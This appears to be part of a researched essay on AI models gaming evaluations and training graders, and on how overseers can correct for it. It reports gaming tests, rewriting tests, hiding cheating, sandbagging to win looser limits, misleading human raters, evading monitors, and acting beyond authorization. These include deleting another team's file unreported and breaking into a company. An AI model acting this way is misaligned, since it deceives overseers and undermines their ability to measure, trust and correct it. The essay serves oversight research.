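The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a narrower definition of cheating than NIST. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action that is outside the scope of the task or against the rules. The definition affects the corrected score. If a model exploits a loophole that the rules didn't mention, NIST would remove the pass, while an evaluator who looks only for broken rules might keep it.

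### The spread between models

An evaluator who compares models needs to know how much they differ in cheating. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives some idea by reporting the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

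| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In Frankel and Kartik's model, the overseer loses information because of differences like these. Suppose two AI models could each solve 50% of the tasks in a test, but one cheats on 0.8% of tasks and the other on 62.8%. If they choose these tasks at random and cheating always works, they would score 50.4% and 81.4%. The average inflation is 15.9 points, and subtracting it from both scores leaves 34.5% and 65.5%. The corrected scores are right on average, but they still differ by 31 points even though the models are equally good.

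Knowing each model's own cheating rate helps, but less for the model that cheats more. The second model passed 18.6% of the tasks honestly and 62.8% by cheating. Its honest ability could be anywhere from 18.6%, if it cheated only on tasks it couldn't do, to 81.4%, if it could have done every task it cheated on. For the first model, the same range is 49.6% to 50.4%. A high cheating rate therefore makes a score too high and also much less informative, even when the evaluator counts the cheating carefully.

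Evaluators can't use the tracker's rates directly to discount scores on other tests either. The rates measure how often a model cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios, but an evaluator needs to know how often cheating turned a failure into a pass on a particular test. The rates are also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

An evaluator also can't assume that a developer's next model will cheat as often as its last one. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate in the tracker, while its Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an even bigger change in a test of whether models exceed their authorization when facing very hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging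 Face, so the test may be better at catching the behavior OpenAI had just worked to remove than other unauthorized behavior.

The same model can also cheat at very different rates in different settings. METR suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a strong effect from neighboring agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A score discount based on how often agents cheat when working alone would be far too small for a team in which one agent had started to cheat.

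### When the detector makes mistakes

All of these corrections depend on finding the cheating. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI uses an AI monitor to read the full record of a model's reasoning and actions. All the models AISI examined tried to cheat some of the time. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce *false positives*, which are honest attempts wrongly flagged as cheating. It also checked the monitor against cheating that people had already found, to estimate how much the monitor misses. Because the monitor misses some cheating, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. The monitor may miss a larger share than this check suggests, because the check can't include tricks that people also overlooked.

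If the evaluator counts flagged passes as failures, false positives make the corrected score too low and missed cheating makes it too high. Suppose three models each take 100 tests and can honestly pass 40 of them. Model A never cheats. Models B and C each pass 20 more tests by cheating, but C hides it better. The detector wrongly flags 5% of honest passes. It catches 80% of B's cheating and 50% of C's.

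| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest passes | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Passes by cheating | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Uncorrected score | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Honest passes flagged | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating passes flagged | 0 | 16 | 10 |
| Score without flagged passes | 38 | 42 | 48 |

The correction shrinks the gap between A and B from 20 points to 4, but the honest model still comes last. An evaluator who knows the detector's error rates can do better. If the detector catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest passes, then

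passes by cheating = (flagged passes − 0.05 × all passes) / (0.80 − 0.05)

For model B this gives (18 − 3) / 0.75, or 20, and for model A it gives 0, so both have a corrected score of 40. But the same formula gives 12 for model C and a corrected score of 48, because it assumes that the detector is as good at catching C's cheating as B's. The evaluator has corrected for differences in how often models cheat, but not for differences in how well they hide it, which now distort the scores as differences in gaming ability did before.

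AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Models also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A low rate of detected cheating could therefore mean that a model is honest or that its cheating is hard to see. METR has said it would worry more about future models that showed much less misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol.

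Detectors can also flag failed attempts to cheat, which don't inflate the score. NIST found that these were far more common than successful ones. Every model it checked on Cybench tried to guess the answer to at least one task, but the guesses never worked. An evaluator who marks every run containing cheating as a failure will throw out a real success if the model guesses wrong and then solves the task properly. If the evaluator excludes those runs instead, the score will rise when a model guesses wrong and then gives up, because a real failure has been removed.

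A single detection error can change a time horizon estimate substantially. In the example with ten 16-hour tasks, counting all four cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of 6.9 hours. Missing one of them would raise the estimate by more than half, to 10.7 hours, and wrongly flagging one of the three honest successes would lower it to 4 hours. METR has only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, so AISI's practice of having people read the records before it publishes a result is probably worth the delay.

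## What changes when the agent is an AI under training?

A misleading test score gives an evaluator a wrong opinion of a finished model, but during training it changes the model itself. In experiments since 2022, models trained for long enough against a fixed grader kept scoring higher while their work got worse. Updating the grader during training reduces the damage. But when researchers corrected a grader for a list of known tricks and then stopped updating it, most of the tricks the model then learned were new.

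### How do AI systems differ from managers?

Investors learned to discount accruals under conditions that AI developers only partly share.

| | Managers | AI systems under training | Easier to oversee |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the truth arrives | Usually within a year or so, as accruals reverse | At once for problems with known answers, perhaps never for open-ended work | Depends on the task |
| Cost of being caught | Prosecution, lawsuits or a lost job | A lower score on one answer | Managers |
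| Speed of adaptation | Quarters or years | Within a single training run | Managers |
| Independent judges | Many investors with their own money at stake | Often one grader | Managers |
| Overseer's power over the agent | Can reward or dismiss | Can retrain, reset, copy and inspect | AI systems |

Accruals reverse whether or not anyone checks them. Some AI work is even easier to verify. A developer who trains a model on math problems can compare each answer with a known solution. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96% of the answers accepted by a simple rule-based checker were right, although the checker recognized only 63% of the right answers. But a counseling session or a short story has no answer key. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly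 about AI replies even when they used a shared, calibrated rubric. If nobody ever learns which replies were good, an overseer can keep making the same mistake indefinitely.

A manager caught inflating profits can lose a career, but a model that tries a trick in training and fails gets a low score for that answer, and the trick becomes a little less likely. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models learning to write code in a setting where they could also rewrite the tests. Their early attempts to rewrite the tests failed, and they went back to solving the problems properly. Later in the same training run, they tried again and succeeded.

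Models also get far more practice than companies do. A listed American company reports its profit four times a year. In the main experiments by Baldo and colleagues, a model wrote 512 answers at each of 200 training steps, about 100,000 in all, and got a score for each one.

Using more graders can help, but only if they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that using several graders together can reduce gaming. But in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found that averaging small graders from successive rounds of training did no better than using the latest one, though averaging helped larger graders more. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a grader built from another AI's judgments inherits that AI's blind spots.

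A developer's main advantage over investors is control of the agent. Investors can dismiss a manager but can't undo what the manager has learned about managing earnings, whereas a developer can go back to a saved copy, run the same model on the same task under different conditions, and examine its internal activity. *From Rebound to Remedy* used that activity to detect attempts to rewrite the tests, and suppressed these attempts by lowering their reward. This control also makes the overseer's mistakes more serious, because training builds them into the agent.

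### How does a correction become the next target?

Many developers train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The grader is a *reward model*, an AI model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. With one common training method, the loop works like this:

1. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits the reward model to their choices. If one answer scores x points more than another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 1/(1 + e^−x). A lead of 1 point means 73%.
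2. The AI system writes several answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores each one.
3. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.
4. The developer notices a trick that earns undeserved points and corrects the grader.
5. Training continues with the corrected score as the reward, so it favors whatever tricks the correction missed.

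Suppose a model writes four answers to one prompt. Two are honest, one uses trick A, which adds 4 points, and one uses trick B, which adds 3. The developer then corrects the grader for trick A but doesn't know about trick B.

| Answer | True quality | Score before | Compared with average | Score after | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary | 5 | 5 | −2 | 5 | −1 |
| Honest, better | 6 | 6 | −1 | 6 | 0 |
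| Trick A | 5 | 9 | +2 | 5 | −1 |
| Trick B | 5 | 8 | +1 | 8 | +2 |

The correction cuts the grader's average error from 1.75 points to 0.75, which makes it more useful for evaluation. In training, however, the correction also doubles how strongly trick B is reinforced. Training doesn't reinforce the better honest answer until the grader catches trick B too, when that answer's score rises to 0.75 points above the average.

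Companies made a similar switch when accounting tricks became easier to check, but their managers had to think of an alternative. An AI under training can switch to trick B as long as it occasionally turns up by chance. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding solutions their developers didn't expect. In one, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to feign success.

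The loop can end if the remaining tricks are too rare for training to find, or if they earn less reward than honest improvement does.

### How far can training go before quality falls?

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of the results. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and tracked its gold score. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

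For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how differently two models distribute their answers. The coefficient α reflects how useful the grader is at first, and β reflects how quickly it becomes misleading. Larger reward models had a smaller β. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5 and falls back to zero when d is about 12. Beyond that, the model is worse than when it started.

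When further training raises an AI's score but lowers the quality of its answers, an overseer can't fix the problem by putting less weight on the score, because the version with the lower score is the better choice. In Frankel and Kartik's linear model, a higher score still indicates higher quality on average, though gaming lowers the weight that the score deserves. Gao and colleagues show that ordinary random noise in a grader has the same mild effect. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to the AI producing answers unlike those the grader learned from.

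The models in these experiments were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formula may fail for models that can. The setup also leaves out mistakes by human judges, because the gold model is right by definition.

More feedback raises the limit, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to the smaller of d and √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to build the grader. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fit this pattern closely. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by only about a tenth.

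The proof assumes that the overseer chooses which answers to compare without using the results of earlier comparisons. A developer who keeps collecting judgments on the model's latest answers breaks that assumption and might learn more from each comparison.

### Does retraining the grader stop the gaming?

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what retraining could achieve. If the developer builds a new grader k times at equal distances, and α and β don't change, then

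gain in gold score = d × (α − β × log(d/k))

The peak then comes k times as far out and is k times as high. In the example above, four rounds would raise the best gain from 1.8 to 7.2. Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea over four rounds, again with a large reward model in place of human judges. In each round, the large model compared the agent's latest answers, the researchers built a new grader from the results, and the agent trained against it. The gap between the new grader's scores and the gold scores shrank each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the agent had moved far enough from its starting point, but after four rounds of retraining it stayed positive. But most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained with every method.

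Keeping the comparisons from every round worked better than keeping only the newest, as the theory of repeated retraining would suggest. Restarting the agent from its original copy each time also helped. When the researchers continued from the latest version instead, the agent carried its early gaming forward despite corrections to the grader, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

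Hong and colleagues updated the reward model at every training step, using an answer key to guide the updates. For each math problem, a rule-based checker picked out a correct answer, and another AI altered it to make it wrong. They then trained the reward model to tell the two apart. The agent's accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120 with a fixed reward model, but did not collapse with the updated one. *CoRe* (2026) applies a similar method to video generation, continually refitting the reward model to the generator's latest output.

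Baldo and colleagues studied a harder case, counseling and creative writing. When they trained a model with only a fixed reward model, about 60% of its counseling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost all its stories contained the word "galactic". They then added penalties that changed during training. Every five steps, a second AI read 32 recent answers, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to score highly, and could propose one new penalty. A third AI checked every answer against the current list and subtracted half a point for each match.

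The researchers used outside benchmarks to estimate true quality:

| Task | Training | Best score | Average near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counseling | With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing | With changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalties made the model better at its peak and prevented most of the later decline. At the end of training, the average counseling reply showed fewer than two of the listed habits, compared with over four without penalties. The most common habits persisted at low rates, so the gaming didn't stop entirely. The method can also penalize a habit only after it has appeared.

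Baldo and colleagues then tried to fix the counseling grader itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each pairing a good reply with one that showed a known bad habit, and added them to the original 30,000 or so. They trained a new model against the corrected grader, which they kept fixed. The model's benchmark score rose and then fell as before while its reward kept rising, though its bad habits were mostly different from the earlier ones.

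This is the most direct evidence that a correction can redirect gaming, but it comes from one task. The researchers also chose the good replies partly by the old grader's scores, so the old grader's other biases could have carried over. Wolf and colleagues had new judgments from their gold model in every round, which may be why their graders kept improving. The two results suggest that a developer needs new ground truth in addition to a list of past tricks.

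The corrected grader was right on 78.6% of ordinary test pairs, compared with 78.5% for the original, so this test gave little warning of the trouble. Neither figure measures how reliable a grader will be once a model starts optimizing against it.

### What if human raters are misled too?

Fresh human judgments can't correct a grader if the model has learned to mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people to judge answers about long stories and 10 students to judge computer programs. The raters had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. They saw work from models before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

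After the AI was trained, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its work, but hardly any more of it was correct. In one version of the story task, they approved 65% of the wrong answers, up from 41%, and their overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. In this case, the raters were too favorable on average and also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

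In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the training setup. The code cut the stories so short that an AI judged 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. The agent therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but could still earn a high score with a persuasive argument.

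Chandna and colleagues reran one of the story experiments with uncut stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the gaming disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, but the gaming still didn't return, so the cuts alone can't explain the original result. They did not rerun the other two experiments or repeat the study with human raters.

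Wen's raters did become worse at judging the models they saw, but it is unclear how often normal training would produce such models. The follow-up suggests that an agent is less likely to learn persuasion when it can succeed honestly and the grader has enough information to reward honest success.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is consistent with the original study. In its experiments, RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements after RLHF.

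### Can overseers notice gaming during training?

An overseer who catches gaming early can step in before the model has learned much of it. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, trained models to write summaries that an AI judge would rate highly. At ten points during training, they compared the judge's ratings with people's. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61. Squaring these figures shows that the share of the variation in human ratings explained by the judge's scores fell from 71% to 37%.

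Their stress test looks for scores that depend on presentation. It changes an answer's format while keeping the content, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and separately changes the content while keeping the format. It then calculates

format share = drop from changing format / (drop from changing format + drop from changing content)

If changing the format lowers the score by 0.3 and changing the content lowers it by 0.1, the format share is 75%. The researchers treated a share above about 60% as a sign of gaming.

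Together with two other checks, the test caught 78.6% of the gaming that people had identified, and 74.2% of its alarms were correct. It typically raised the alarm three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. When an alarm triggered countermeasures, such as switching judges or lowering the scores of answers that relied on formatting, people preferred the model's work 60.4% of the time, up from 52.1%.

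The stress test alone caught only 12–18% of gaming that didn't depend on format, such as flattery or invented citations. Tracking the correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings caught 67–71% of it, but this requires a steady supply of reliable human ratings. Akter and colleagues tested only judges that stayed fixed during training, so their results may not apply when the judge and the model keep adapting to each other.

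### What if visible misconduct disappears?

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got three very different ability estimates because the model cheated so much. But METR found the misconduct somewhat reassuring. Much of it was overt, and OpenAI had detected it and told METR, which suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed more dangerous behavior. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

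Penalizing a model for detected misconduct can teach it to hide the misconduct. METR therefore approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks and its overseer detects 80% of those cases. The next model seems to misbehave much less.

| | Earlier model | Later model, if better behaved | Later model, if better at evasion |
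|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with misconduct | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Share of cases detected | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Visible misconduct | 8% | 2% | 2% |

An overseer who still assumes an 80% detection rate will conclude that the true rate is 2.5%, whichever later model they have. GPT-6 Astra has since shown a similar drop in OpenAI's test of unauthorized actions, but we can't tell from the drop alone which explanation is right.

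METR argues that settling the question takes deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide. With that access, investigators could plant known cases of misconduct and measure how many the monitors catch. If the monitors still caught 80% of realistic cases, better behavior would be the more likely explanation. Training records would also help, because a drop in detected misconduct is less convincing if it began when the developer started penalizing whatever the monitors flagged. The drop is more convincing if it also appears in checks that weren't used in training.

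For some kinds of cheating, an overseer can rerun a test with the known leaks closed, as Cursor did, instead of relying on detection. If a later model scores equally well with and without those leaks, it probably isn't depending on them.

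## What can an overseer do besides adjust the inference?

An overseer who can't tell honest scores from inflated ones can still give agents less reason to inflate their scores. One way is to announce a weight below the fixed point and stick to it. In Frankel and Kartik's linear model with m = 1, for example, the overseer would commit to a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.68.

### Committing to a lower weight

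If the overseer subtracts the right average, its mean squared error in that model is

error = (1 − b)² + m²b⁴

The first term grows when a low weight gives agents too little credit for real differences in quality. The second is the gaming that still gets through. Frankel and Kartik also divide the error another way, into information that gaming destroys and misuse of the information that remains. For m = 1 this gives:

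| Weight | Information destroyed | Misuse of what remains | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 0.59 (commitment) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |

The overseer can get better data by deliberately giving the signal a little less weight than it has at the fixed point. A small cut always helps, because it reduces gaming right away and using the data slightly wrong does almost no harm.

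Once the agents have acted, the overseer is tempted to switch to the weight that best fits the new data, which would cut the error to 0.258. But if agents expect the switch, they game more, and the error goes back to 0.318.

Commitment usually reduces the error only a little, from 0.50 to 0.46 at m = 2 and from 0.80 to 0.77 at m = 10. Commitment can help much more when the worst agents are the strongest gamers. In an extreme case, a weight of 2 leads bad agents to close half the gap between their scores and those of good agents, and the overseer can recover the truth by doubling the remaining gap. But if gaming is slightly easier, the weight rises a little further each time the overseer re-estimates it. Near a weight of 4, bad agents close almost the whole gap, so the overseer learns almost nothing from the scores.

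Competing overseers can't easily keep such a commitment. A bank that deliberately underuses credit data will judge borrowers less accurately than its rivals do, and borrowers will keep gaming the data to get loans from other banks. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect colleges to use admissions tests less accurately when they compete more, unless a government or an agreement among colleges limits the weight they give the tests. Companies that choose AI models from a public leaderboard would have the same problem, since no single buyer has much effect on how developers train their models.

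The advice reverses if the overseer values gaming ability enough in itself, as a university might value test preparation. At m = 1, the overseer should go above the fixed point if gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what it wants to predict.

### Passing on only a combined score

An overseer can't break a commitment if it never sees the data it would need to do so. Ball models an intermediary, such as the credit-scoring company FICO, that observes several features of a borrower but gives the lender only one score.

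Suppose a borrower's quality is the sum of two independent features, each with a variance of 1. Borrowers can game the first, with m = 1, but not the second. Ball's model then gives these results:

| Arrangement | Weight on the first feature | Weight on the second | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender sees both features | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.318 |
| Lender sees only the score | 0.62 | 1.08 | 0.299 |
| Lender commits to a rule | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.289 |

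The intermediary underweights the feature that borrowers can game and overweights the other, so the lender can still use the score without adjusting it. If the lender saw the features separately, it would change the weights to 0.72 and 1, and borrowers would go back to gaming more. The method needs at least two features, because a lender could rescale a score based on only one.

The lender must accept less information, and everyone must trust the intermediary to keep the details private. Extra features also have limits when the lender can see them all. In an online appendix, Ball proves that no equilibrium reveals everything if agents differ in their ability to game every feature and none of these abilities can be worked out exactly from the others.

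### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested a rule designed to account for the gaming it would cause. They gave 1,557 people in Kenya a phone app like those of digital lenders, which decide who gets a loan based on how people use their phones.

The researchers first recorded how people used their phones when they had no reason to change how they used them. They then paid randomly chosen people for single behaviors, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, to learn how easily people could change each one. Sending texts was much easier to inflate than making calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as those at the 10th.

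The researchers used these measurements to build rules for predicting traits such as income. A standard rule used the weights that best fit ordinary behavior, while the *robust* rule used the weights that would work best after people had responded to them. For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents to a person's payment for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule added 0.54 cents and subtracted 0.11 cents, and it used evening texts instead of incoming texts.

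Finally, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as having a certain trait, such as a high income. Some people saw the exact rule, while others knew only which trait the app rewarded. The table shows the typical payment error across all traits.

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reason to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
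| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule did slightly worse than the standard rule when nobody gamed them, and clearly better when people knew the rule. Compared with the hidden standard rule, error was 23% higher when the standard rule was disclosed but only 9.3% higher when the robust rule was disclosed. The difference between the two hidden rules could be due to chance, and so could the difference for income alone.

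Both rules were inaccurate even without gaming, since the phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income. So the experiment shows that an overseer can limit the extra harm from gaming, but it doesn't show that the resulting judgments were good. The researchers' model predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rule when it was disclosed, but the actual error was $4.64, so people gamed that rule much less effectively than expected.

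In a simulation with severe gaming, Björkegren and colleagues compared the robust rule with one that was repeatedly retrained. Even after 1,000 rounds of retraining, the retrained rule had a squared error of between 1,100 and 8,400 once people responded to it, compared with about 7 for the robust rule. The retrained rule's error on the data used to fit it was below 2, so an overseer who checked it only against past data would have thought it accurate.

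AI developers could run similar experiments more easily, because they can give the same model the same task under different rewards. But they would have to repeat the measurements for each new model, and they could adjust only for the kinds of gaming they had thought to measure.

### Hidden and random rules

Keeping the rule secret worked fairly well in Kenya. When people knew only which trait the app was meant to detect, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75% when they could see the rule. But secrecy can fail suddenly. Björkegren and colleagues cite a report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for months, then took $30,000 in one day.

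A grader is even harder to keep secret during AI training, because every score reveals something about what it rewards. With enough scores, a model can learn to exploit patterns in its scoring without seeing its rules.

The overseer can also randomize its rule, but this doesn't help in the linear model. Suppose m = 1 and the overseer uses a weight of 0.40 half the time and 0.78 the other half. Agents who don't know which weight they will face respond to the average, 0.59, so they game as much as they would under a fixed weight of 0.59. The overseer's error rises from 0.289 to 0.338 because it uses the wrong weight every time. Ball proves that random linear scores never beat fixed ones in the scoring model either.

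Randomizing a decision can help when it depends on a sharp threshold. If the pass mark is 50, an agent that deserves 49 can get the whole reward by adding one point. If the chance of passing instead rises steadily from zero at 40 to certainty at 60, one more point adds only 5 percentage points to that chance. Some good agents will fail by bad luck, but fewer agents will find gaming worthwhile. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Braverman and Garg, who argue that random decisions can make such yes-or-no judgments more accurate.

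### Keeping some signals out of training

In the linear model, a signal reveals quality perfectly when its weight is zero, because no agent gains by gaming it. But an overseer who uses the signal gives it weight, and agents then have a reason to game it. AI developers can partly avoid this problem by training a model on some signals and using others only to evaluate it. OpenAI's decision not to train its model against the chain of thought follows this logic.

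A signal kept out of training can still affect which model a developer releases. Suppose 80% of training runs produce a model that misbehaves openly, 15% produce a well-behaved one, and 5% produce one that misbehaves in ways the check misses. A developer who trains once and gives up if the model fails the check has a 5% chance of releasing a misbehaving model. If the developer instead retrains until a model passes, the released model has a 25% chance of being one that misbehaves.

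The check is as accurate as before, but the second developer has given evasive models more chances to get through. Training directly on the check would probably be worse, because evasive models could then become more common than one in twenty. To keep the check useful, a developer would have to investigate why a model failed before trying again, and keep a record of failed attempts. The developer would then lose a quick way to remove bad behavior.

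### Occasional checks against ground truth

When the truth is hard to find, an overseer can check a random sample of agents. Suppose inflation varies between agents with a standard deviation of 10 points. Checking 100 agents gives the average inflation to within about 1 point, so the overseer can be nearly right on average with modest effort. This does little to help it compare the agents it hasn't checked, since their inflation still varies just as much.

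Checks can also discourage gaming, but rare checks need to carry a penalty. In the linear model with m = 2, suppose the overseer checks one agent in ten and judges those agents by their true quality, with no penalty for inflation. Inflation still benefits the other nine, so m effectively falls only to 1.8. An unchecked score then explains 53% of the variation in quality, up from 50%.

Suppose the overseer accepts unchecked scores at face value but deducts 9 points for every inflated point it finds. An agent that inflates its score by one more point gains 1 point nine times in ten and loses 9 points one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing. If agents care only about their average payoff, they stop gaming and the signal becomes fully informative, which would make gaming harmless in all three senses.

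Deterring gaming with a penalty would also require the overseer to commit to keep checking. Once agents stop gaming, the checks find nothing, and an overseer who has to pay for them will be tempted to stop. For AI systems, the penalty deters only gaming that the checks can detect. A developer can easily give a large negative reward to an answer that expert graders find inflated, but if some tricks fool the experts too, training will favor those tricks.

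### Finding out who is most willing to game

An overseer could try to learn which agents have the strongest tendency to game, instead of checking agents at random. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) gives each agent a number for its aversion to gaming and looks for the agents with the lowest numbers. One of its examples is health insurance plans that report false diagnoses. It assumes that all agents face the same rewards and the same basic costs of changing their data, so differences in how much they game reflect differences in their willingness to game.

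This assumption may be reasonable for insurers that follow the same billing rules, but it is less reasonable for AI models, since one model may cheat more than another only because it is better at finding loopholes. To predict how a model will behave after the loopholes are closed, an overseer has to separate its willingness to cheat from its skill. The distinction may not matter to an overseer who only wants to predict inflation.

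### Setting limits on an AI agent

An overseer can also limit what an agent may do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) uses *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules when agents have private information and goals of their own. One of its examples concerns *sandbagging*, in which a model games a test by deliberately doing badly on it. A model may gain from a low score because developers often place tighter restrictions on models that seem more capable.

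In the example, each task has a right action between 0 and 1, which the model can identify but the overseer can't. A model with a bias of 0.4 aims for an action 0.4 higher than the right one. A model with a capability of 0.8 can't take any action above 0.8. The overseer tests each model's capability and then sets a cap on its actions, such as a spending limit. A low cap restrains a biased model but also prevents it from taking a high action when that would be right. If the overseer knew the model's bias, the best cap would be 1 minus the bias, or the model's capability if that is lower.

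The crucial assumption is that a strong model can pretend to be weak, but a weak one can't pretend to be strong. Consider two cases:

| Case | Model | Capability | Bias | Best cap if the overseer knew both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model less biased | Weaker | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Stronger model less biased | Stronger | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Stronger model more biased | Weaker | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
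| Stronger model more biased | Stronger | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the first case, the stronger model gains nothing by sandbagging, because a lower score would bring a tighter cap. The weaker model would do better under the looser cap but can't pass the test. The overseer therefore does as well as if it knew each model's capability and bias.

In the second case, the stronger model would fail the test on purpose to get the cap of 0.8. The overseer can't do better than giving both models the same cap. If the two models are equally common, the best shared cap is about 0.71, which is too tight for the weaker model and too loose for the stronger one. The average squared error is about 0.047, compared with 0.042 if the overseer could tell the models apart and 0.064 with no cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that whenever bias rises with capability, testing does not improve on a well-chosen shared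 cap.

### Are more capable models less biased?

The evidence described earlier is mixed. In Gray Swan's tracker, flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated less than open-weight ones, but the studies Rogero compared had conflicting results.

Even if stronger models tend to be less biased, measuring a model's capability would not be enough to determine its bias. The example assumes that bias is a known function of capability, so an overseer who measures one learns the other. In practice, two equally capable models can have different biases because their developers trained them differently. If both models in the example could take any action, and their biases were 0.1 and 0.4, a capability test could not distinguish them, and the best cap would again be about 0.71 for both.

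The assumption that weak models can't pretend to be strong is also doubtful. It holds for tests that a model can pass only by doing the work, but METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much cheating can inflate a capability score. In the first case above, a weaker model that got a high capability score by cheating would receive the loosest cap despite having the larger bias. The overseer would therefore have to solve the original problem of inflated scores before relying on this solution to sandbagging.

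Better ways to inspect a model's aims would help in many cases. Bergemann and colleagues treat interpretability as anything that reduces the overseer's uncertainty about bias. They find that it is more valuable when models are less biased on average, because those models get looser caps, which give them more freedom to misuse. But when average bias is high, reducing the uncertainty can make the overseer worse off. This is because a more varied group with the same average bias includes some nearly unbiased models that use their freedom well, while the cap limits the harm from the rest.

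Rewards can do more than caps, but only if the overseer can measure what it wants to reward. In the general version of the model, an overseer who can observe both the action and the right answer can get the best possible result by setting the right reward for each combination of the two. An overseer who can't observe the action can still reward the AI for honest reports, but not for acting on them.

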